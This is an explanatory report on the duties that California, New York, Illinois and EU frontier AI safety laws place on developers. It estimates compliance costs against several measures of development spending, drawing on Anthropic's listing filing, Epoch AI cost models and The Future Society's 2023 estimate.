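# What AI safety obligations cost frontier developers, compared with what they spend on development

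## What the laws require and how a cost ratio is calculated

Frontier AI safety laws require developers of the most capable AI models to assess those models for severe risks, secure them against theft, document them and report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union's requirements began to apply in August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. The laws concern foundation models, which learn from broad data sets and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.

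Opponents of such duties have argued from the start that compliance would be expensive enough to make companies build fewer models or build them elsewhere. Supporters answer that the cost is small compared with what the same companies spend on chips and training. Both are claims about the ratio of compliance costs to development spending, which people can define in quite different ways. To calculate it, we need to know what the laws require and which spending to compare the cost with.

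### Who the laws apply to

In all three states, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step on a computer (a floating-point operation, or FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The California statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenues, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) set the same two thresholds.

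The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and it has no revenue condition. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the category for the most capable models, "GPAI models with systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A company whose largest model is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP therefore currently has the full set of duties in the EU but none of the frontier duties in the three states.

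The laws use training compute as a proxy for capability, which is what legislators care about. The European Commission defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. But nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, and a developer needs to know its legal position before it starts a training run. SB 53 reflects this need. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complicated the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute largely meets those criteria, since a developer has to plan for it when booking the chips. However, a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the frontier moves, which is presumably why the review is annual.

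The revenue condition has a different purpose, which is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", in the words of SB 53's findings. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The law therefore has two tiers. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the New York and California statutes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical incidents, but only the large ones must write a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send regular summaries to the state.

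New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that set its threshold by compute spending rather than revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. It covered developers that spent more than $100 million a year on compute. That would have made relative cost easier to estimate, because the denominator of the cost ratio would have been at least $100 million for every covered developer. A revenue threshold doesn't guarantee this minimum, although a company that earns $500 million and trains above 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to spend little on compute.

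### The duties and their deadlines

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with New York State by that day. The state had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that its framework and audit duties start a year later.

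In the EU, the duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the documentation duties of all providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Open-source models are exempt from some of these unless they pose systemic risk. INNOQ's *Article 55*, an online edition of that provision, lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers developers one way to meet these duties and sets most of the precise European deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models from before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

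The table shows the duties of a large frontier developer in the three states and of a provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk in the EU.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow a safety framework; review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | As in California | As in California, from 1 January 2028 | Under the Code: confirm a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch; assess it yearly |
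| Testing | No prescribed tests; assess catastrophic risk as the framework provides; summarise results at each release; send summaries on internal use, by default every three months | As in California | As in California, with release summaries in machine-readable form | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing; under the Code, a full risk assessment before launch |
| Security | Framework must cover the protection of unreleased model weights | As in California | As in California, from 1 January 2028 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
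| Documentation | Transparency report before or at each release; keep unredacted text for five years | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 | Technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content; under the Code, keep model documentation for ten years |
| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Without undue delay; under the Code, two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure |
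| Audit | None | None | Yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later | None in Articles 53 or 55 |

Most of the money is likely to be in the testing and security rows, but none of the three state statutes names a test that a model must undergo or a security standard that a data centre must meet. They require the developer to publish a description of its own approach and follow it. A company with an ambitious framework therefore takes on a larger legal duty than a company with a thin one, so no one can work out the cost of compliance from the statute alone. The European wording in Article 55 goes further because it requires "state of the art" evaluation, a standard the developer doesn't control, and it may come to require more work as testing methods improve.

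The auditor under the Illinois act checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency section and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test the model again. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, and it must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

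Some smaller duties fall outside the six rows. California and Illinois require an anonymous internal channel for staff who want to raise safety concerns, with monthly updates to the person who used it. New York and Illinois charge large developers a pro rata share of what it costs the state to administer the law. The charge depends on the regulator's budget and how many companies share it, so a developer cannot calculate it from its own accounts.

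### The formula

A cost ratio divides the cost of compliance by a stated measure of development spending. For a given year:

r = (F + vN) / D

F is the yearly fixed cost, which a developer pays however many models it releases. It covers keeping the framework up to date, the Illinois audit, the state fees, the staff channel and most security. v is the cost per model, which covers the evaluations before a release, the transparency report and the technical documentation. N is the number of models released in the year, and D is the chosen measure of spending. Incident reports fit neither F nor v very well, because their number depends on what goes wrong. The simplest treatment is to add their expected yearly cost to F. The formula excludes fines and the cost of a delayed launch because they are not spending on compliance.

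In an invented example, F is $10 million, v is $2 million and N is 5. Compliance then costs $20 million a year. If D is $100 million, the ratio is 20 per cent.

N is harder to determine than it looks. The state laws require a transparency report for every new frontier model and every "substantially modified" version of an old one, and each developer explains in its framework how it decides what is substantial. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification or fine-tuning of a model creates a new one. Two companies with the same release calendar could thus report different values of N. The formula also assumes that N is the same with and without the law. If a law led a company to release fewer models, vN would shrink and the ratio would look better, but this would not be a real saving.

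Writing a first framework, setting up a reporting channel and rebuilding access controls around model weights are largely first-year expenses, while reviews, quarterly summaries and audits recur. If the one-off cost is K, its benefit lasts T years and the recurring fixed cost is f, then a reasonable yearly figure is F = K/T + f. For example, if K is 20, T is 4 and f is 5, then F is 10, but the first-year bill is 25. An opponent of a law can accurately quote the first-year bill of 25, and a supporter can accurately quote the recurring cost of 5.

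### Gross and incremental cost

Gross compliance cost is everything a developer spends on meeting its legal duties. Incremental cost is the part that it would not have spent without the law. Writing F₀ and v₀ for what the developer would have spent anyway on the same work, the incremental ratio is:

r(incremental) = (F − F₀ + (v − v₀)N) / D

The gross cost of compliance can be much higher than the cost the laws add. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, as "an industry best practice", and the New York legislature made the same finding. Both statutes also accept a system card or model card, the technical document that many developers publish with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required items. A company that already does these things was already spending a good share of the gross cost.

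The size of that share is hard to estimate. The findings give legislators' reasons for passing a bill and do not measure any developer's budget. Legislators also found that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. The baseline is uncertain too, because some companies may have written their frameworks in anticipation of regulation, in which case part of their "voluntary" spending is an early effect of the law. A company can also drop a voluntary practice when money or time runs short, but not once the law requires it. The incremental cost of a law may therefore be close to zero in its first year and substantial in its fifth.

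Because the state laws overlap, the cost of any one depends on which laws came before it, and adding up separate gross estimates for each state would count the same framework three times. Morrison Foerster found that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine went further and described the three state laws together as a de facto national standard. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Skadden expects developers to look for ways to fold the Illinois duties into any compliance programmes they already have for the other two states. For a company that already complies with both, Illinois adds very little beyond the audit, machine-readable summaries, another disclosure statement and another fee.

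Gross cost measures how much a safety programme costs to run. Claims that a law would deter development should be based on the incremental cost, because a company that would have paid for the tests anyway has no reason to build fewer models when the tests become compulsory.

### The choice of denominator

"What developers spend on development" could mean any of the following:

- **The final training run.** The amortised cost of the one run that produced the released model: the share of the hardware's value that the run used up, plus energy. It leaves out the experiments and failed runs that came before.
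- **Research and training compute.** All computing for development over a year, including those experiments and failures.
- **Total compute spending.** The same, plus the computing that serves users.
- **Research and development expense.** The accounting category, which includes salaries and sometimes a good deal of work unrelated to frontier models.
- **Total operating cost.** Everything the company spends to run its business in a year.
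- **Capital expenditure.** Purchases of chips, buildings and other assets that last for several years.

If a year's final runs are counted together, the second measure includes the first and the third includes the second, so D grows at each step and r falls even though compliance costs stay the same. Capital expenditure is different because it records the purchase of assets that will last for years, many of which will be used to answer customers' queries and never to train a model. For a company that also runs a cloud business or a search engine, the figure may include a great deal of spending unrelated to its frontier models.

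In the invented example, compliance cost 20 against a D of 100, a ratio of 20 per cent. If the fixed cost F were 20 instead of 10, the total would be 30 and the ratio 30 per cent. If F stayed at 10 but D were 10,000, the ratio would be 0.2 per cent. An error by some factor in F or v alone changes r by less than that factor, because the other term in the numerator stays the same, whereas changing D by some factor changes r by the same factor in the opposite direction. For the largest companies, the gap between the cost of one training run and a year's capital expenditure is also much wider than the gap between most competing estimates of a compliance officer's hours.

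The numerator has to match the denominator. If D is the cost of a single training run, then the cost of compliance must also be for a single model:

r(per model) = (F/N + v) / D(run)

In the example, this gives a compliance cost of 4 per model, which is 10 per cent of the cost of a training run at 40. Dividing the whole year's compliance cost of 20 by the cost of that one run gives 50 per cent, which is five times too high because the developer released five models. This mistake is easy to make when the cost of a famous training run is public and the company's yearly spending is not.

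D may already include the cost of compliance. For instance, a company's total compute spending includes computing time for safety evaluations. If compliance costs 20 and all other spending is 100, compliance is 17 per cent of the total but 20 per cent of the other spending. The difference hardly matters at low ratios.

### Where the numbers can come from

Estimating all the terms takes several kinds of evidence. Company accounts and securities filings are the best guide to D, but they rarely separate safety work from other research. Where accounts are missing, outside researchers can estimate the cost of a training run from hardware prices and running time. They can estimate F and v from the bottom up by listing the tasks a law creates, guessing the hours and multiplying by wages. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the result is only as accurate as the guesses. Government agencies publish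 similar hour counts when they propose rules, mostly for paperwork. Prices for evaluations and security work are more concrete, but the total also depends on how many tests a law requires.

Other evidence helps show whether the cost matters. Economic reasoning can show whether an expense of a given size should change a company's decision to build a model. Statements by companies and campaigners are weak evidence of amounts, because they record what the speakers expected or wanted legislators to expect. What companies do after a law takes effect is harder to fake. A developer that keeps releasing models under the new rules has shown that it could bear the burden, but the dollar cost can't be calculated from the releases alone.

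## What frontier developers spend: company accounts and cost models

Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final training run, but the larger spending totals used for comparison with safety costs have to come from the companies themselves. For the leading American developers, these figures came mostly from leaks until October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes Claude, filed to list its shares and had to publish its finances.

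### Epoch AI's model of a training run

The best-known cost model, from the research group Epoch AI, adds up the costs of hardware, energy and staff (Cottier et al., *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, 2024). Hardware cost is the amortised cost of the chips, servers and networking. For example, if a $1 billion cluster loses its value evenly over four years, a three-month run uses up a sixteenth of that value, or about $63 million. Energy cost is the cluster's power draw multiplied by the length of the run and the price of electricity. Staff cost is the pay, including shares, of the people who worked on the model.

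These results are dated, but people still quote them. The hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, a pace that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. For a few models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the development cost, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Comparing safety costs with hardware and energy alone can therefore leave out nearly half of what a model cost to develop.

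Newer cost estimates for single runs are scarce because developers of closed models rarely publish the inputs, so anyone who wants a current figure has to calculate it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier runs grows four- to fivefold a year, but notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

### How to price a run

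The simplest method assumes that the developer rents every chip by the hour:

chip-hours = C / (s × u × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × p

C is the training compute in FLOP, s is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the share of peak speed the run achieves) and p is the rental price per chip-hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does 4×10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three state laws, would therefore take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $139 million.

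OpenAI's computing capacity and spending provide a rough check on the price of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that the company's capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, and cites media reports that it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If capacity grew evenly, OpenAI had an average of about 1.05 million H100-equivalents and paid roughly $1.75 per chip-hour. If more of the growth came late in the year, the average was lower and the price closer to $2.

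According to the same Epoch analysis, from May 2026, hourly chip prices have risen by about 30 per cent during the year, as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for scarce capacity. The rise is unusual, because AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At $2.60 per chip-hour, up from $2, the run would cost about $180 million.

Switching to a newer chip doesn't necessarily make the run cheaper. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second at the same precision, so at 40 per cent utilisation the run takes just 31 million chip-hours. The run is cheaper than on H100s only if a B200 rents for under $5.85 an hour.

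One of Anthropic's deals gives a rough upper limit on the price of compute. In 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site. If the entire payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost just under $400 million. The true rate must be lower because the payment also covers part of the second site.

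The cost is proportional to C, so at $2.60 an hour a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $18 million and a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.8 billion. If utilisation is 30 per cent instead of 40, every figure rises by a third. Epoch AI found only a slight upward trend in utilisation, a factor of about 1.1 a year, in the 22 models for which it had estimates. Rental prices include the owner's profit, so for a company that trains on its own chips, this method usually gives a higher figure than Epoch's depreciation model.

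### What Anthropic's filing contains

On 26 October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025. It had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its total operating cost was about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 53 per cent.

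Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion is useless as a measure of development spending because most of it was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

Anthropic's amended filing in November showed that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 per cent of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That was more than in the entire first half. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note from 18 November, Epoch researcher Josh You put the annual rate at close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. If spending keeps growing at that fourfold annual rate, dividing compliance costs by last year's spending gives a ratio about four times too high for this year, even if the estimate of compliance costs is exact.

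Part of the latest increase reflects higher prices. About $5 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term contracts for compute. The company says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Paying more for the same chips raises D and lowers the cost ratio, even though the company has done no more development.

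Total operating cost is a good measure of what a company can afford but not of what it spends on building models, because it includes sales staff, lawyers and offices. Anthropic's total of $17.5 billion in the third quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

The filing also lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Because the commitments span many years, dividing one year's compliance cost by the total would make the ratio far too low.

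None of the coverage of the filing cited here gives a figure for safety or compliance spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document by a writer who follows AI safety, lists ten main takeaways, none of which is a safety budget. The first includes the complaint that the company is downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic's computing time for safety evaluations presumably falls under compute and infrastructure, and the evaluators' salaries under staff costs. The published figures therefore help estimate D, but they give no value for F or v, the fixed and per-model costs of compliance.

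Details that would help to price individual runs are missing as well. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. When they wrote, Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies either. Without those contracts, outsiders can't divide Anthropic's bill by the number of chips it rents.

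### Research compared with serving users

Answering customers' queries, known as inference, uses the same kinds of chips as training, so a total for compute covers both. Epoch AI separated the two for Anthropic's 2025 spending using reports in *The Information*, a technology news site. Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies $9.7 billion of expenses. The site also reported that training had cost $4.1 billion. At a gross margin of 40 per cent, delivering the product cost the other 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch treated as inference compute. The remaining $2.9 billion was staff and everything else.

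On these figures, research and training took 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch calls the estimates somewhat speculative because they rely on second-hand reports and "optimistic" projections from December 2025, but they fit the later filing fairly well. Anthropic has now reported spending $2.334 billion in the first half of the year, which leaves about $4.5 billion of the estimated $6.8 billion total for the second half. The company then spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

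Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, published the same split in their own listing documents in January 2026. Epoch's breakdown, in millions of dollars, is as follows:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
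| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Research took 79 per cent of Minimax's compute spending and 95 per cent of Z.ai's. Both companies had little revenue, and so few paying users to serve. The research share should fall as a company's sales grow. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute bill was not quite four times as large, so its 2025 research share of 60 per cent is probably too high for 2026. If research now takes 40 to 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending, which is running at $40 billion a year, it costs $16 billion to $24 billion a year. That range is a guess, but even the low end is nearly four times the 2025 figure.

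### Why the final run understates development cost

Anthropic's research and training compute in 2025 cost about 30 times as much as a single run of 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour. Part of the gap exists because the company trained several models, and perhaps larger ones. Much of the rest is the cost of experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. A 2025 Epoch analysis found this pattern at OpenAI, where the final training runs of released models used a minority of the research compute in 2024.

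The cost of development should include experiments and researchers' salaries, because a developer can't produce the final model without them. Neither the rental method nor a compute total includes the salaries. A ratio based on the final run alone therefore exaggerates the burden of compliance, possibly by a factor of ten or more for a large company. It is still useful for the narrower question of how much a law adds to the cost of one more model once a company has paid for its research.

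### OpenAI's compute budget

OpenAI has not published accounts comparable to Anthropic's, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is about triple the $16 billion reported for 2025, which matches Josh You's estimate that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. The $50 billion covers serving users as well as research.

OpenAI's figures probably leave out some of the computing used to run its models. Microsoft sells access to the models through its own cloud service, Azure, and Epoch AI presumes that the figures exclude the chips used for that service. Including those chips might raise OpenAI's total computing capacity by around 25 per cent, and at most by half. It would not add to what OpenAI spends on developing models, because the chips are used only to answer queries.

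### Why capital expenditure overstates it

The largest figures are for capital expenditure. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, were expected to spend a total of nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. This is a combined figure, so it can't serve as D for any one developer. A single company's share of it wouldn't be a fair measure of frontier development either.

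The equipment lasts well beyond the year of purchase. Axios notes that some of the money also goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity. Epoch estimates that the hyperscalers' spending is growing by about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, each year's purchases cost far more than the value older equipment loses that year.

Companies also use much of this equipment for work other than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Part of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. The other half is split between Google DeepMind, its frontier laboratory, and uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind, including serving its models, accounts for slightly under half of Google's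 total. Meta has no comparable cloud business, but third-party estimates from mid-2025 suggest that it used about half of its computing power for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. It has probably shifted towards frontier AI since then. Epoch could not say how much Microsoft and Amazon use for their own frontier models.

The two effects multiply. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years and uses half of it for frontier AI. The frontier half costs $10 billion a year, some of which goes on serving users. Compliance costs of $20 million would be 0.02 per cent of capital expenditure but 0.2 per cent of that yearly cost.

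Capital expenditure instead understates compute spending for a company that rents its chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute and infrastructure expense. Other companies buy most of the equipment. In one arrangement, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the same expansion.

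In deals like these, the same chips are capital expenditure for the buyer and compute spending for Anthropic, so adding the two together counts them twice. According to Tully, Anthropic has begun to buy chips itself for some dedicated data centres, which takes far more capital than renting them. Its own capital expenditure may therefore soon change a lot, and a sudden rise would partly reflect the switch from renting to owning.

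### What one per cent buys

The next table shows the yearly compliance cost that would equal 1 per cent of each measure. The first row covers a single run, so it shows the compliance cost for one model instead of a yearly cost. The annual rates are the third-quarter figures multiplied by four.

| Measure of development spending | Amount | 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 FLOP at $2.60 per H100-hour | $180 million | $1.8 million |
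| Anthropic, research and training compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $41 million |
| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure, annual rate in late 2026 | $40 billion | $400 million |
| OpenAI, all compute, planned for 2026 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Anthropic, total operating cost, annual rate in late 2026 | $70 billion | $700 million |

A compliance budget of $41 million would thus be 1 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 but about 0.1 per cent of its current compute bill. Research and training compute, plus researchers' pay, comes closest to what most people mean by the cost of developing AI, but it has the weakest data, because the best figure for Anthropic is a year old and comes from leaks. The figure for total compute spending is more recent and comes from the company's own accounts, but it includes the cost of serving users.

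## The Future Society's bottom-up estimate for the EU rules

Company accounts do not report the cost of compliance, but it can instead be estimated by pricing each task that a law creates. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does this for general-purpose models. It estimates that compliance costs between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the investment needed to build a model, with the lowest percentage for the largest models.

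The think tank published the memo in December 2023, as the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission approached their last round of negotiations on the AI Act. Based on its estimate, it recommended stricter binding requirements than the negotiators were then considering. An advocate of binding rules has an interest in a low figure, so the assumptions need checking. The think tank did try to avoid underestimating the cost by using San Francisco salaries and pessimistic guesses about failed tests, and it called the result a preliminary, back-of-the-envelope estimate.

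The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the Parliament's June 2023 text, which never became law in that form. It would have required the provider of a foundation model to show, with the help of independent experts, that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The provider would also have had to check its data sources, keep technical documentation for ten years and run a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for following the rules. The Future Society chose this text because it considered the alternatives under negotiation far less demanding, and it treated the result as an upper bound on what the Act could cost.

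The estimate is meant to cover only the costs that the rules add. It leaves out work that The Future Society believed developers did anyway, such as fine-tuning models to filter harmful speech. The three remaining items are internal evaluations, external evaluations, and documentation together with quality management.

### The bill for a model of 10^24 FLOP

For internal evaluations, the memo adds five full-time staff for three months. Three are legal or operations officers on €200,000 a year, who together cost €150,000 for the quarter. The other two are research scientists or professional red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. They each earn €424,906 a year, the highest salary the authors could find in an Anthropic job advertisement, and together cost about €212,500. The total is about €362,500. These five are in addition to the red-teaming staff the company already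 employs.

The figure for external evaluations starts from a single evaluation that lasts one month. Outside experts work ten days at $3,000 a day, for a total of about €27,600. The developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to support them, which costs €34,400. A flat €30,000 covers the evaluator's fees and other wages. The Future Society assumes that one model in ten will fail and need a second evaluation, so it multiplies the total of about €92,000 by 1.1 to get €101,162.

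The €30,000 figure is based on other industries, where official product checks cost from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. In 2023 there was no comparable market for evaluating AI models, because academics and non-profits did most of the work. The Future Society expected evaluations to become something like routine product audits as the market matured. The figure is therefore a forecast, and evaluating frontier models may never become routine enough to justify it.

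The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management would cost €360,000. This figure comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes software for screening job applicants. Technical documentation for such a system costs up to €30,000, and a quality management system about €330,000. A general-purpose model is more complicated, but Article 28b required less of its provider, and The Future Society assumed that these two differences would offset each other.

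The quality management system makes up 40 per cent of the estimated cost for a 10^24 FLOP model. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller included the system in an earlier estimate of what the Act would cost. Commission staff left it out of theirs because most companies that make AI systems already have one, and they said that counting it would be "misleading". Leaving it out here would lower the estimate from about €824,000 to €494,000.

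A developer that releases five models a year also needs only one quality management system, so most of the €330,000 should go into the fixed cost F, not the cost per model v. Charging the full amount to every model makes the estimate too high for a company with frequent releases.

### From 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP

The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute, rising from three months at 10^24 FLOP to four at 10^25 and 5.33 at 10^26. Across the same three sizes, the chance of failing the first external evaluation rises from 10 per cent to 50 and then 90 per cent. At 10^26 FLOP, each external evaluation also takes three months instead of one, which raises its price to €216,000. Documentation and quality management cost the same at every size.

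| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Compliance cost | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Cost ratio in the memo | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

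The published ratios are reproducible, but getting 1.34 per cent requires adding the compliance cost to the investment before dividing. Dividing the €824,000 compliance cost by the €60.7 million investment alone gives 1.36 per cent. The difference is immaterial at this size.

From 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, compute grows 100-fold, investment 33-fold and compliance cost only 1.7-fold. The steep fall in compliance cost relative to investment therefore follows directly from the scaling assumptions, which nobody had data to test at the top end. In December 2023, The Future Society counted no models above 10^26 FLOP and only two above 10^25, one of them unconfirmed.

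The amount of outside evaluation assumed seems low for the largest models. An average of 1.9 evaluations at 30 expert-days each is 57 days of work, or less than three months for one person. The Code of Practice now requires developers to assess at least four kinds of systemic risk, from biological weapons to loss of control, which would leave about 14 working days for each.

The 1.34 per cent figure has lost most of its relevance. It is for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below the final Act's threshold for systemic risk. The provider of such a model normally has to document it, but doesn't have to carry out the evaluations that make up more than half of the estimated cost.

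### The price of a whole cluster

These ratios divide the compliance cost by the cost of buying all the hardware for a training run and employing the staff for a year. The Future Society started with GPT-4, assuming 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million. As a check, it attributed 70 per cent of OpenAI's reported 2022 spending on computing and data, which was over $400 million, to chips, and got €259 million. To the €289 million it added €124 million for networking and other hardware, €41 million for half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, and less than €2 million for energy. The total was €457 million, and the compliance cost of about €1 million was 0.22 per cent of that.

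For other models, The Future Society scaled hardware and energy in proportion to compute and kept staff costs constant. At 10^26 FLOP, this implies a cluster of about 117,500 A100s, which no developer would build today. At the speed and utilisation used above to price a run, about 32,000 of the newer H100s could finish the training in three months. If each H100 cost twice as much as an A100, the H100s would cost a little over half as much in total as the A100s.

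The Future Society defended using the chips' purchase price on the grounds that capital is the bottleneck. It wrote that cloud companies often had no cluster large enough for a frontier run, so developers had to invest in their own chips. That is fair for a start-up that must raise the money before it can train anything, but it no longer describes the whole industry, since Anthropic rents most of its computing power. The Future Society argued that compliance is an investment too, because it improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers, and that the estimate ignored the lasting value of both chips and compliance. But chips bought for one run can train other models and serve users for years, whereas most of the work of evaluating a model has to be done again for the next.

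The next table shows the same compliance cost for a 10^26 FLOP model (€1.41 million, or about $1.53 million at the memo's exchange rate) as a share of other measures of spending. The amortised figure again assumes a three-month run on hardware that lasts four years.

| Measure of spending | Amount | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, energy and a year of staff, as in the memo | €1,993 million | 0.07% |
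| Amortised cluster, energy and a year of staff | €171 million | 0.8% |
| Final run at $2.60 per H100-hour | $180 million | 0.8% |
| Final run at $2 per H100-hour | $139 million | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's compute spending, annual rate in late 2026 | $40 billion | 0.004% |

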